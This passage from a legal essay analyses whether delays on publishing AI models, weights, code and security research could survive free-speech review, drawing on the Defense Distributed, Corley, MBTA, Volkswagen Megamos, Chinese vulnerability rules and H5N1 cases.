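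Developers would answer that part of the danger lies in what a model tells its users. If the government mainly wants to stop a model from explaining how to make a poison, its reason depends on the content of the answers, even if the computing threshold looks neutral. A government worried about both those answers and computer attacks would face a question the Supreme Court left open in *TikTok*, which is how to treat a law with mixed reasons. To improve its chances, it would need evidence that lawmakers would have passed the rule because of the computer attacks alone.

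The threshold is also only a rough guide to danger. It would delay a large model that only forecasts the weather and miss a smaller one trained for hacking. Under *TikTok*, Congress may address only part of a problem, so missing some dangerous models may not invalidate the law. Delaying harmless large models is a bigger concern if a test could clear them in a week, because the remaining seven weeks of waiting would achieve nothing. The government would need to show that the tests usually take about 60 days, or let developers release a model as soon as it passes.

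A hold on papers about biological weapons is content-based on its face, so the government would have to satisfy strict scrutiny and overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The government would have a compelling interest, since an attack could kill a very large number of people, and the rule would affect very little AI research. Opponents would say that the same papers help scientists develop vaccines and screen orders for dangerous DNA. They would also suggest milder measures, such as asking authors to leave out the few most dangerous steps.

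The rule's weakest point is that instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous when the 60-day hold ends as when it began, unless someone has used the time to block the method. The government would have a much stronger case if it could name a specific fix that the delay allows time for, such as an update to DNA-screening software that takes two months to install. Without one, a court might conclude that the hold postpones the harm without preventing it, and a permanent ban would be even harder to defend.

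Suppose researchers write 50,000 AI papers in a year, of which 50 would really help someone build a biological weapon. A hold on every AI paper would delay 999 harmless papers for each dangerous one. A hold limited to biological weapons might catch the same 50 dangerous papers and 150 harmless ones, or three for each dangerous paper. The narrower rule burdens far less speech, but it is more clearly content-based in the legal sense. A legislature that widens its rule to look neutral therefore makes it harder to show that the rule does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

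Exceptions would not easily solve this problem. If Congress exempted medical AI from a general hold, the rule would again depend on topic. TikTok's lawyers raised a similar objection to an exemption for apps whose main purpose is posting product or travel reviews, but the Court did not rule on the objection because the exemption did not apply to the part of the Act that named TikTok. Congress could also let officials waive the wait for urgent safety warnings. Dearborn lost partly because its waivers had no written standards, so the law would have to define which warnings qualify, and an official would have to judge each paper by its content.

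## Gun files, software and model weights as speech

A 60-day hold on releasing large AI models would face intermediate scrutiny only if releasing a model counts as speech. If it doesn't, the First Amendment would not apply, and the government would need little more than a rational reason for the wait. The government would not have to set a deadline, go to court or explain why 20 days would be too few.

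The laboratory in the earlier example, which found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from AI models, could publish a paper explaining the method or source code that carries it out. It could also post the weights of a model it has already stripped, or charge customers to query that model over the internet. All four spread the same discovery, but people read the paper, while hardly anyone can learn anything by reading the weights. The longest-running lawsuits over the line between speech and machinery concern computer files that let a machine make a gun.

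### The State Department and the Liberator pistol

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that Cody Wilson founded to promote the right to bear arms. In December 2012 it began posting free files for gun parts, and it later added files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol without a serial number. Anyone with a 3D printer can make one. The company's lawyers say that millions of downloads followed (Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

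In May 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials decided whether they fell under the arms-export rules, the same rules that had once required Daniel Bernstein to get a licence for his encryption code. The company complied and asked for a decision. The department issued one in June 2015, a month after the company sued. By then the hold had lasted two years.

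The company and a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, asked for a preliminary injunction so that they could publish while the lawsuit continued. The trial judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the refusal by 2 to 1. Judge W. Eugene Davis (2016) wrote for the majority that mistakenly blocking publication would harm the company only temporarily, whereas files posted online would remain available around the world even if the government later won. The majority based its decision on the balance of harm and the public interest, and declined to say whether the company was likely to win on the First Amendment, according to a passage quoted in the National Law Review.

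Judge Warren had compared the two possible mistakes in much the same way when he stopped the hydrogen bomb article, and both comparisons have the same flaw. Nobody can take back what is published on the internet, so a judge who considers only which mistake can be undone will side with the government almost every time. Courts normally limit that argument by also weighing the strength of the free-speech claim, which the majority did not do.

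Judge Edith Jones dissented. According to the Export Law Blog, she argued that posting lawful, unclassified information for free on a domestic website was not an export because it involved no trade. She also pointed out that the department's warning letter defined "export" far more broadly than its lawyers did in court. Under the letter's definition, showing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counted as an export, so a lecture to a class with one foreign student might have needed a licence.

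The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2017, though five judges voted to rehear it (Blackman, 2017, *5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed v. Department of State*). A dissent repeated Jones's complaint that the company had been "effectively muzzled for over three years" (Midpage, *Defense Distributed v. United States*). The dissenters thought that calling the harm temporary did not answer the company's claim, because even a brief loss of free speech was an irreparable injury. The Supreme Court then refused to hear the case (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*).

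In a settlement on 29 June 2018, the State Department agreed to propose new rules that would let the files circulate, to suspend the old rule until then and to send the company a letter approving publication. The federal restraint had lasted five years, and no appeals court had decided whether the files were speech. The company posted them again in July, and people downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times. Several state attorneys general sued to undo the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle suspended the permission within days. From August to November the company took orders online and mailed customers the files on USB drives and memory cards.

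### The Third Circuit's five questions

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general, without waiting for the federal courts, threatened to sue the company under the state's nuisance and negligence laws and wrote to two firms that provided its internet services. In November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, other than a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. The law is a lasting ban, but anyone challenging a delay in publishing such files would first face the same question of whether the First Amendment covers the files at all.

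The case took more than seven years to get an answer from an appeals court, partly because the courts disagreed about where it should be heard. A Texas judge moved it to New Jersey in 2021, the Fifth Circuit ruled the move unlawful in 2022, and the trial court in New Jersey refused three times to send it back.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled for the state. Blackman and Flores reprint the unanimous opinion, in which Judge Cheryl Krause separated two questions that courts often merge. The first is whether the First Amendment covers something, meaning that a court must examine the restriction under it. The second is whether the speaker wins once the court has done so. Krause held that the amendment can cover computer code, but that a judge cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Purely functional code, with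 no expressive purpose, use or intent, gets no First Amendment review. To decide whether particular code is covered, a court should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code, which people can read, or object code, the translated version that a computer runs;
- how the person who writes or uses the code interacts with it;
- who is communicating with whom, for example one programmer with another, or a person with a machine;
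- whether the code is meant to perform a function, express an idea or do both;
- what the code communicates, if anything.

Krause did not explain how to weigh these factors or how many must favour the speaker. They would probably favour protecting a laboratory's script for stripping safeguards if the laboratory wrote it in Python, annotated it and published it for other researchers to check. The case for protection would be weaker if the laboratory released the same program as a ready-to-run download for people who never read the code.

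Much of Krause's reasoning is persuasive. She borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to do it, yet nobody has a right to rob one. A rule that all code is speech would also cover ransomware. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score in *Junger*, because nobody uses a score for a purely mechanical purpose, while plenty of code does nothing except run a machine.

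Her comparison with aeronautical charts is weaker. In the decisions she cited, courts treated a chart as a technical product, more like a compass than a book. But those cases were about who should pay when a pilot relies on a faulty chart. The courts did not consider whether the government could forbid someone to publish an accurate one.

Krause also read *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court's ruling on pharmacy records, narrowly. She treated its statement that creating and spreading information is speech as a side remark, and attributed the result to Vermont's wish to suppress drug companies' marketing. Protection for a research paper does not depend on that remark, since a paper argues and explains in ordinary language, but protection for a dataset or a file of model weights might. If other courts adopt Krause's reading, a laboratory seeking protection for such files will need to argue more than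 that they contain information.

The plaintiffs lost mainly because they told the court too little about the files. They listed file formats, said that the files did not run by themselves, and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. Krause could not tell which files the law covered or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add detail, but they declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not hold that gun files are not speech, and it did not address the arguments about prior restraint or content-based rules. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code.

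### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The lawyers Blackman and Flores argue that the Third Circuit has split from the Sixth, which in *Junger* considered what code can do only when weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers this at the start, where the answer can end the case. They add that the Second and D.C. Circuits agree with the Sixth, although the government had conceded the point in the D.C. Circuit's case. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a trial judge in Florida called its approach persuasive and adopted the five factors in another dispute over code. The judge denied temporary relief because the pleadings lacked the facts needed to apply them.

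Krause rejected *Junger* by name, so the disagreement is real, but this case may be a poor one for settling it. *Junger* concerned source code, while many of the gun files are designs opened in drawing software, and the Sixth Circuit has never ruled on those. The thin complaint gives the justices another reason to wait for a fuller record. They could also take the case without discussing code, since the petition's first question is whether New Jersey should have sent the lawsuit back to Texas.

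New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), shows that the Court asked for a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and at the start of December the docket listed no decision on whether to hear the case.

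### Code that is speech and still illegal to post

A court can also find that the First Amendment covers software and still uphold the government's restriction. The Second Circuit did so in *Universal v Corley* (2001). Film studios had encrypted DVDs so that they would play only on licensed machines. A Norwegian teenager and others wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption and let users copy the film. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the program on the magazine's website. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools made to defeat such protections.

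The trial judge accepted that DeCSS was speech but found that the law was aimed at what the program did. According to the appeal opinion on Leagle, he permanently barred Corley from posting the program or linking to sites that carried it. The Second Circuit agreed, and Judge Jon Newman's opinion held that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code when programmers use them to convey information. But the ban applied to DeCSS because the program could instruct a computer to unlock a disc, and Newman held that this capacity was not speech. He therefore treated the ban as content-neutral, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it.

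Corley's side could argue that DeCSS did nothing until a person chose to run it, but Newman thought that requiring a brief human action, such as a mouse click, did not make the program's function any less important. Defense Distributed makes a similar argument about its files with better support, since Blackman and Flores say that making a gun from the files takes further software, hardware, materials and human judgment.

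*Corley* would help a government that wanted to delay the release of the laboratory's script. If a user can strip a model's safeguards by running one command, officials can say that they object to what the command does, just as the studios objected to unlocked discs. They could still leave the laboratory free to publish its paper. Delaying the paper would be much harder to justify under this reasoning, because the paper can cause harm only by teaching someone.

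The decision has limits as a model for a delay rule. Newman was reviewing an order a judge had issued after a trial, about a program whose purpose nobody seriously doubted, whereas a waiting period would stop code before anyone had proved it did harm. The copyright law also targeted tools built for one forbidden task, while an AI model that can break into computers can also check contracts and write poetry.

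### Are model weights speech?

Model weights are a hard case, unlike the source code in *Junger*, which people can read. A large model has billions of weights. Rozenshtein, who denies any general right to distribute them, points out that even a skilled engineer cannot tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it by computer. People send weights to one another mainly so that a machine can use them. He accepts that speech and function lie on a spectrum, but places weights well towards the functional end. In his view, weights do not count as speech just because someone can learn about the model from them, any more than a new padlock does because the best way to explain it may be to let someone take it apart.

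Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, reach the same conclusion based on how people use weights. They argue that weights are not a medium of human communication, so spreading them is conduct. They also treat weights as valuable operating assets that people may want to steal or misuse, which makes an order to hold them back look more like a rule about securing equipment.

The strongest reply is that some researchers do study weights. They need the numbers to compare models, trace how a model reaches an answer and test whether someone has hidden a flaw in it. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, with leading academics among the signatories, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on weights might unconstitutionally "hinder scientific dialogue". Biologists also publish the raw output of DNA sequencers as evidence, though nobody reads it.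 Rozenshtein considered this comparison and answered that weights are primarily used to make a computer do something. That is true of most downloads, but perhaps not of every release. A developer who gave weights to 50 researchers so that they could check a published claim would have a better case under the Third Circuit's test than one who posted them for anybody to run.

Rozenshtein makes another concession that could matter more. He accepts that withholding weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government could not ban a video game on the ground that its object code is unreadable, because players have a right to the game. He replies that most people use models over the internet and never need the weights. This reply works well for a company that already sells access. It works less well for a university that cannot afford to run its model for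 the public and releases the weights instead, because withholding the weights would withhold the model itself.

Even if a court held that the First Amendment covers model weights, it might follow *Corley* and allow the government to regulate what the weights do. Coverage would still help the developer, because officials would have to produce evidence of a real harm and show that the delay was not much longer than necessary.

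### Answers from a running model

A customer who pays for access to a model sends a question and gets back text, images or code, but never the weights. The text looks like speech, though it is hard to say whose.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that a model's output is nobody's speech. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any content for almost anyone, so a particular answer does not carry the developer's message. The user asked for the answer but did not write it. On this view, a law that stops a model from producing instructions for a weapon does not restrict anyone's speech, and courts should treat it more like a safety rule for a dangerous product.

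The best reply is that the First Amendment also protects readers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The senders were abroad, and the Court relied on the rights of the American addressees. Salib's supporters can answer that humans wrote that mail, but a reader who wants to know about vaccines or tax law loses the same information whether a person or a model would have supplied it.

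In 2026 the lawyer Corbin Barthold argued that model outputs are protected, relying partly on the interests of readers. He also compared developers to newspaper editors, because they choose training material, write rules for how a model should answer and correct answers they dislike. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that an algorithm may simply carry out people's "inherently expressive choice", but she also questioned whether any human choice remained if a company left such decisions to a large language model. Developers can predict the tone of an answer, and perhaps its limits, but not what a model will tell a particular user.

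Barthold's argument is stronger for readers than for editors, but it is harder to apply to a delay on launching a model, because the government would not be suppressing any particular answer and customers could keep using older models while they waited. A court might then apply only intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to the law on TikTok's ownership. The reader's claim is also weak when a model sends its output to another machine. An AI agent that logs in to a server and deletes its files is communicating with a computer, and Newman held in *Corley* that giving instructions to a computer is never protected.

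### From most to least protected

If the government wanted to hold back each of the five things for the same 60 days, their protection would probably run in this order:

1. The research paper. Its place at the top is settled. Courts still have to decide whether some very short and narrow hold on a paper could survive, but the First Amendment plainly applies.
2. Source code. The Second and Sixth Circuits cover it, and the Third will do so when the authors show that people use it to exchange ideas. Second place is therefore fairly safe, though the amount of protection is not, since *Corley* let a court ban a program for what it did.
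3. Paid access to a running model. This is a guess. Customers receive text that they can read and argue with, and charging for it does not remove protection, any more than it does for a newspaper. The government also has less need for a long delay, because the company can later refuse certain requests, suspend a customer or switch the model off. If courts accept Salib's argument, access could fall to last place.
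4. A file that makes an object. This is also a guess, because the Third Circuit left the question open. A person can open a gun design, turn it around on a screen and learn how the parts fit together, so the file has a better claim than a list of numbers. A state can still say that it cares only about the gun that comes out of the printer.
5. Model weights. Last place is a guess too, although a better supported one. No appeals court appears to have ruled on them. People can hardly read them, their main use is to run a machine, and nobody can take them back once they are public, which was the consideration that decided the Fifth Circuit's case in 2016.

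Laboratories often release a paper and model weights on the same day. If the danger lies in a model whose safeguards have been removed, officials can delay the weights and let the paper appear. A court applying strict scrutiny to a delay of the paper would ask why they had not done that. They would have an answer only if a competent reader could use the paper alone to remove another model's safeguards within the 60 days.

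## Security flaws withheld until they are fixed

A delay is easiest to defend when someone can use the time to fix the flaw. Security researchers already accept such delays. They usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw, set a publication date and publish on that date, a practice called responsible disclosure. The usual wait is six weeks for software and six months for hardware, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). Manufacturers sometimes want longer than researchers will give, and judges had to settle such disputes in Boston in 2008 and in London in 2013. China has made the wait compulsory since 2021.

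### Ten days in Boston

Three MIT undergraduates, Zack Anderson, RJ Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, were due to speak at DEFCON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, on 10 August 2008. Their subject was the fare system of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), the public agency that runs Boston's subway. They had learned how to reprogram a CharlieTicket, which stores its value on a magnetic stripe, to hold up to $655.36, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. Their announcement of the talk, quoted in the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), opened with "Want free subway rides for life?" and promised to release the software they had used.

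The students met a sergeant from the MBTA and an FBI agent on 4 August. They promised a confidential report and left believing they had settled the agency's concerns. The MBTA sued four days later. On Saturday morning Judge Douglas Woodlock, who was covering weekend emergencies, held a hearing while the students listened by telephone. Their lawyer told him that nobody in the audience could forge a ticket because the talk would leave out how to calculate the checksum, a number on the ticket that reveals tampering.

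Woodlock still issued a ten-day order against giving out any "program, information, software code, or command" that would materially help someone attack the fare system. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2008) shows that he refused to stop the students from saying that someone had broken the system's security, because he did not count the MBTA's embarrassment as damage. He also declined to go through the slides and mark what they could show, so the students had to guess, and could be held in contempt of court if they guessed wrong. Their lawyer objected that the sensible response to such a vague order was to cancel the talk, and the students did cancel it.

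Woodlock acknowledged that the First Amendment was at stake, but he did not apply the heavy presumption against prior restraints. The harm he feared was lost fares of at least $5,000, the minimum loss under the statute the MBTA relied on, which is far less serious than the sinking of a troopship. He thought the harm to the students was minimal, and he faulted them for not following the industry's own practice on disclosure. There was some basis for that criticism, because Anderson had submitted the talk to DEFCON in May but the students met the MBTA only six days before they were due to give it.

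### Why the judge refused five months

The case, *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008), then passed to Judge George O'Toole of the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts. The MBTA told him that it needed about five months to repair the CharlieTicket and proposed an injunction that would have run until 1 January 2009. On 19 August O'Toole refused the injunction and dissolved Woodlock's order, which by his count had three days left.

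O'Toole based his decision on a statute, not the Constitution. To get an injunction, the MBTA had to show, among other things, that it would probably win its case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer. The MBTA argued that a lecture transmits information. In the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *MBTA v. Anderson, Transcript from Hearing on August 19, 2008* (2008), O'Toole answered that the transmission probably has to go to a computer, not to an audience. He reasoned that "information" appears in a list of technical terms and that Congress seemed to have had viruses and worms in mind. He assumed that the students might still have unpublished information that could help a forger, but said this made no difference.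 He also found the $5,000 loss speculative.

The ruling therefore protects researchers less than its result suggests. O'Toole expressly did not base it on the First Amendment, so it leaves open whether Congress could ban the publication of unrepaired flaws. Such a ban would give the government the statute it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. It would also be content-based, and a court would have to decide the First Amendment question that O'Toole avoided.

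The order was also a poor way to keep the information secret. According to the MBTA's own lawyer, the students' slides had been online without a password since 30 June. The MBTA then attached the slides to a public court filing, and on 11 August it asked the court to limit the order to non-public information. The MBTA could fairly say that some details were still secret, including the checksum method and the students' software. But the students said they had never planned to reveal the checksum, so the order added little protection for it.

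The ten-day restraint was shorter than the one in the *Progressive* case, but it covered the weekend of the conference, which was over by the time O'Toole ruled. The MBTA dropped its claims against the students in October, and by December the two sides were working together to improve the fare system, work that might have begun in August without a lawsuit.

### Two years in London

The English case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip system in car keys that keeps the engine from starting without the right key. The French company Thales designed its secret algorithm in the mid-1990s and licensed it to a Swiss chip maker, EM Microelectronic. The chips ended up in millions of Volkswagen's cars, including Porsches and Bentleys, and in other manufacturers' cars. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege, computer scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, found a serious weakness in the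 algorithm in 2012. They told EM that November and planned to publish in August 2013 at the USENIX Security Symposium in Washington.

The researchers gave nine months' notice, well over the customary six. But EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen, three steps down the supply chain, did not learn of the paper until 23 May 2013. By then Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England. Volkswagen asked the researchers to remove the algorithm from the paper, and they refused. On 25 June Justice Colin Birss of the High Court granted an injunction that lasted, in principle, until a full trial.

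Volkswagen's claim rested on the law of confidence, which protects secrets against people who know, or ought to know, that someone obtained them improperly. In England a buyer may generally take a product apart and use what she learns, so the researchers would have had a strong legal position if they had worked from the chip itself, which would have cost about €50,000. They instead extracted the algorithm from the software of Tango Programmer, a €1,000 tool for making car keys. Birss thought it likely that the tool's Bulgarian maker had obtained the algorithm improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, a lawyer and a cryptographer whose critique barnoldlaw (2013) excerpts at length, were "especially puzzled" by how readily he reached that conclusion and found little evidence for it in the published judgment.

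Under section 12(3) of Britain's Human Rights Act, a claimant who wants to block publication before a trial must be likely to show at trial that publication should not be allowed. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the test is flexible, but that judges should be "exceedingly slow" to block publication if they are not satisfied that the claimant is likely to succeed. The judge, Birss, was satisfied that Volkswagen was. He then weighed academic free speech, which he valued highly, against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He put the cars' security first because publishing the algorithm would help thieves and the researchers could make their main point without it.

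He was scornful about responsible disclosure, calling it a "mantra" that the researchers used to justify what they had already decided to do. Carolina and Paterson reply that he misunderstood the term. He described it as telling the manufacturer in advance, but left out the fixed date on which the researcher will publish whatever the manufacturer has done. Companies in a long supply chain would otherwise have little reason to hurry. This is a good reply to the criticism of the researchers' conduct, but a weaker one to car owners, who gain nothing if the deadline passes without a repair. Carolina and Paterson accept that researchers sometimes wait longer when a serious flaw has no simple fix.

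The injunction covered only key sections of the paper. Verdult still spoke at the symposium that August but could not discuss the flaw in the algorithm. In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, a short notice that replaced the article, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) printed a cryptographic hash of the final text. The hash revealed none of the text but would let them prove later what they had written.

The researchers reached an agreement with Volkswagen, and the case never went to a full trial. The paper appeared in August 2015 with one sentence removed. That sentence described a component of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). USENIX (2015) published the paper as a supplement to its 2013 proceedings.

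Two years was a long delay if only one sentence had to be removed. The delay also doesn't seem to have made any repair possible. The published paper, as quoted by SOLV (2015), mentions measures against two of the attacks it describes, which exploited weak keys and poor key updates. But the dispute before Birss was over the algorithm, not those weaknesses, and the algorithm was already built into chips in millions of cars. The delay may have stopped a few thieves from learning the method, but drivers also had to wait to find out that their keys were weak.

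### The European test and *Spycatcher*

Birss weighed speech against theft under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which British courts apply through the Human Rights Act. Its first paragraph protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. The second lets a government restrict that freedom if the law provides for the restriction and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed purposes, including national security, preventing crime and protecting information received in confidence. A restriction is "necessary" only if it meets a pressing social need and goes no further than that need requires. The First Amendment has no such list, so an American court starts with a presumption against the government instead of weighing the competing interests from the outset, as a European court does.

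The leading judgment on temporary publication bans arose from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Wright planned to publish the book in Australia, and the British government sued there to stop him. In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* reported some of his allegations. English judges then barred both newspapers from publishing what Wright had learned as an officer until a trial could take place. In July 1987 the book went on sale in the United States, and anyone could bring a copy into Britain. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still kept the ban in force by 3 to 2, and did not lift it until October 1988.

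In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom*, decided in November 1991, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny". This applies especially to the press, because news is "a perishable commodity" and even a short delay may destroy all its value. By 14 votes to 10, the court accepted the first year of the ban, up to 30 July 1987, because the government had an arguable claim to secrecy that publication would have defeated before any trial. It unanimously found a violation after that date, when the House of Lords chose to continue the ban, because the book at issue had already been published and there was no longer a secret to protect.

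The first half of the judgment would alarm an American publisher, because the European court tolerated a ban of more than a year to preserve a legal claim, far longer than the restraint in the Pentagon Papers case. The second half limits restraints more strictly than some American practice. Judge Warren's refusal to lift the *Progressive* injunction after the secret had been found in a library would be difficult to reconcile with *Spycatcher*.

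In the car-key case, Volkswagen could rely on the first half, since publishing the algorithm would have left nothing for a trial to decide. The researchers had a partial answer in the second, because anyone with €1,000 and enough skill could extract the algorithm from Tango Programmer as they had. Carolina and Paterson stress that Birss acknowledged that others could lawfully obtain the algorithm and publish it. Still, an algorithm hidden inside a program is less public than a book on sale in New York, and a judge could reasonably treat the two differently. The stronger objection is to the length of the ban, because an injunction meant to last until a trial needs a trial date.

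Courts can reach different results under Article 10. In 2008 the Dutch chip maker NXP sued to stop researchers from the same group at Radboud from publishing flaws in the Mifare Classic, a smart-card chip used on public transport in the Netherlands, London and Boston (in the CharlieCard). The Dutch judge refused to block publication, holding that a democratic society has a great interest in the publication of scientific results and that the researchers had dealt carefully with NXP. Communications of the ACM expressed doubt that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands or elsewhere on the continent. That may be right, but the two cases also differed in where the information came from. The Dutch team had worked out the card's cipher by studying the card, so NXP could not argue that they had obtained it from suspicious software.

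### China's rule against publishing first

China regulates the disclosure of security flaws directly rather than leaving it to lawsuits. In July 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security and the Cyberspace Administration issued the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect that September.

Under Article 7, a company that supplies hardware or software and learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry's platform within two days. The report must include the affected versions and the flaw's technical characteristics. The company must also arrange a repair and warn its users. The two-day deadline does not apply to independent researchers, who are only encouraged, under Article 6, to tell the manufacturer.

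Researchers face Article 9, which governs publication. Its main restrictions are these:

- Nobody may publish a flaw before the manufacturer has provided a fix. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must first consult the manufacturer and report to the industry and public security ministries, which assess the case.
- Anyone who publishes a flaw must publish the repair or other precautions at the same time.
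- Nobody may publish details of flaws in systems that network operators are using, or release tools built specifically to exploit flaws.
- During major national events, publication needs the public security ministry's approval.
- Nobody may give an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation or individual, except the product's manufacturer.

The exception for foreign manufacturers is important because so much of the world's software comes from outside China, but it did not keep Alibaba Cloud out of trouble. In November 2021 one of the company's engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that runs on a vast number of servers, and followed responsible disclosure practice by reporting it to the American foundation that maintains the program. Chinese media reported the next month that the industry ministry had suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud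 for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies could conclude that the ministry expects early notice of flaws even in products they did not make.

Evidence on what the government does with the reports is less direct. Microsoft said in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used more previously unknown flaws over the past year, probably because of the reporting rule. The timing fits, but Microsoft could not show that any particular attack began with a report to the ministry. In *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry's platform shares the reports with bodies tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If they are right, the rule keeps flaws from the public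 while giving them, before they are fixed, to people whose job includes exploiting them.

An American court would almost certainly strike down a U.S. law that copied Article 9, because it would restrict speech on a particular subject, set no deadline for the ministries and not require them to go to court. China's constitution also guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not strike down government rules for violating that guarantee.

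### Who decides that the wait is over

| | Boston, 2008 | London, 2013–2015 | China, since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The transit agency sued | Volkswagen sued | Any flaw without a fix |
| Length | Ten days; the agency wanted about five months | About two years | No limit |
| End point | A judge found that the statute probably did not apply | A settlement, before any trial | A fix, or early publication after official assessment |
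| Who decides | Federal trial judges | A High Court judge | The manufacturer and two ministries |

The researchers who gave more notice were delayed longer. The MIT students gave the MBTA six days and missed one conference, while the Megamos researchers gave the chip maker nine months and had their paper held back for two years. The outcomes differed because Volkswagen could rely on the law of confidence, while the MBTA had only a computer crime statute that did not fit the case.

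Article 9 is the only one of the three that ties the end of the wait directly to the repair, but it gives the decision to the company with the most to lose from publication. A manufacturer that never issues a fix can keep the flaw out of print indefinitely unless the ministries step in, and the researcher cannot appeal to a judge. The fixed date in responsible disclosure puts pressure on the manufacturer to repair the flaw, but the flaw may be published before the repair is ready. A statute could combine the two by ending the wait at the fix or after a set number of days, whichever came first, and letting only a court extend it, on evidence that the repair was under way.

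The choice would matter for the laboratory that has found a way to strip the safeguards from AI models. Companies can change models that run on their own servers, so if the method works on those, six weeks might be plenty. Weights that people have already downloaded are more like the chips in Volkswagen's cars, because the developer cannot recall them. A rule that delayed the paper until every copy was safe would prevent its publication forever. The same problem would arise if an AI system found a weakness in a cipher built into hardware.

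## The bird flu papers and conditions on public money

Software companies can use a waiting period to repair a flaw, but 60 days would not have made anyone immune to a new influenza virus. In late 2011, American officials alarmed by two papers on bird flu asked the authors to leave out the dangerous details. The papers appeared the following year, several months late and with their methods included, although no American official had ordered a delay. The Dutch government went further and required one author to get an export licence for his manuscript. American public money had paid for both experiments, so the case also raises the question of whether a government can use a contract to require a delay that it could not impose by law.

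### Two experiments on ferrets

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread through the air between mammals. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could. The team mutated the virus and passed it from the nose of one sick ferret to another until it spread through the air, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Ferrets are the usual substitute for people in influenza research. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that as few as five mutations could be enough for the virus to spread this way.

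Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result using less virulent strains. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had supported both teams. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

Before either journal published, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts that advises the American government, reviewed the manuscripts. It recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors. In its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011), the NIH called the recommendations "non-binding". It also promised a secure way to share the details with people who needed them for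 public health, which made this a plan for staged release. People involved called the request a first, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

Nobody had to comply with the request, and American law did not stop researchers from posting such a paper online themselves. Because the government had not issued an order, there was none for a court to review. The request still had weight because it came from the government that had paid for the work and would decide on future grants.

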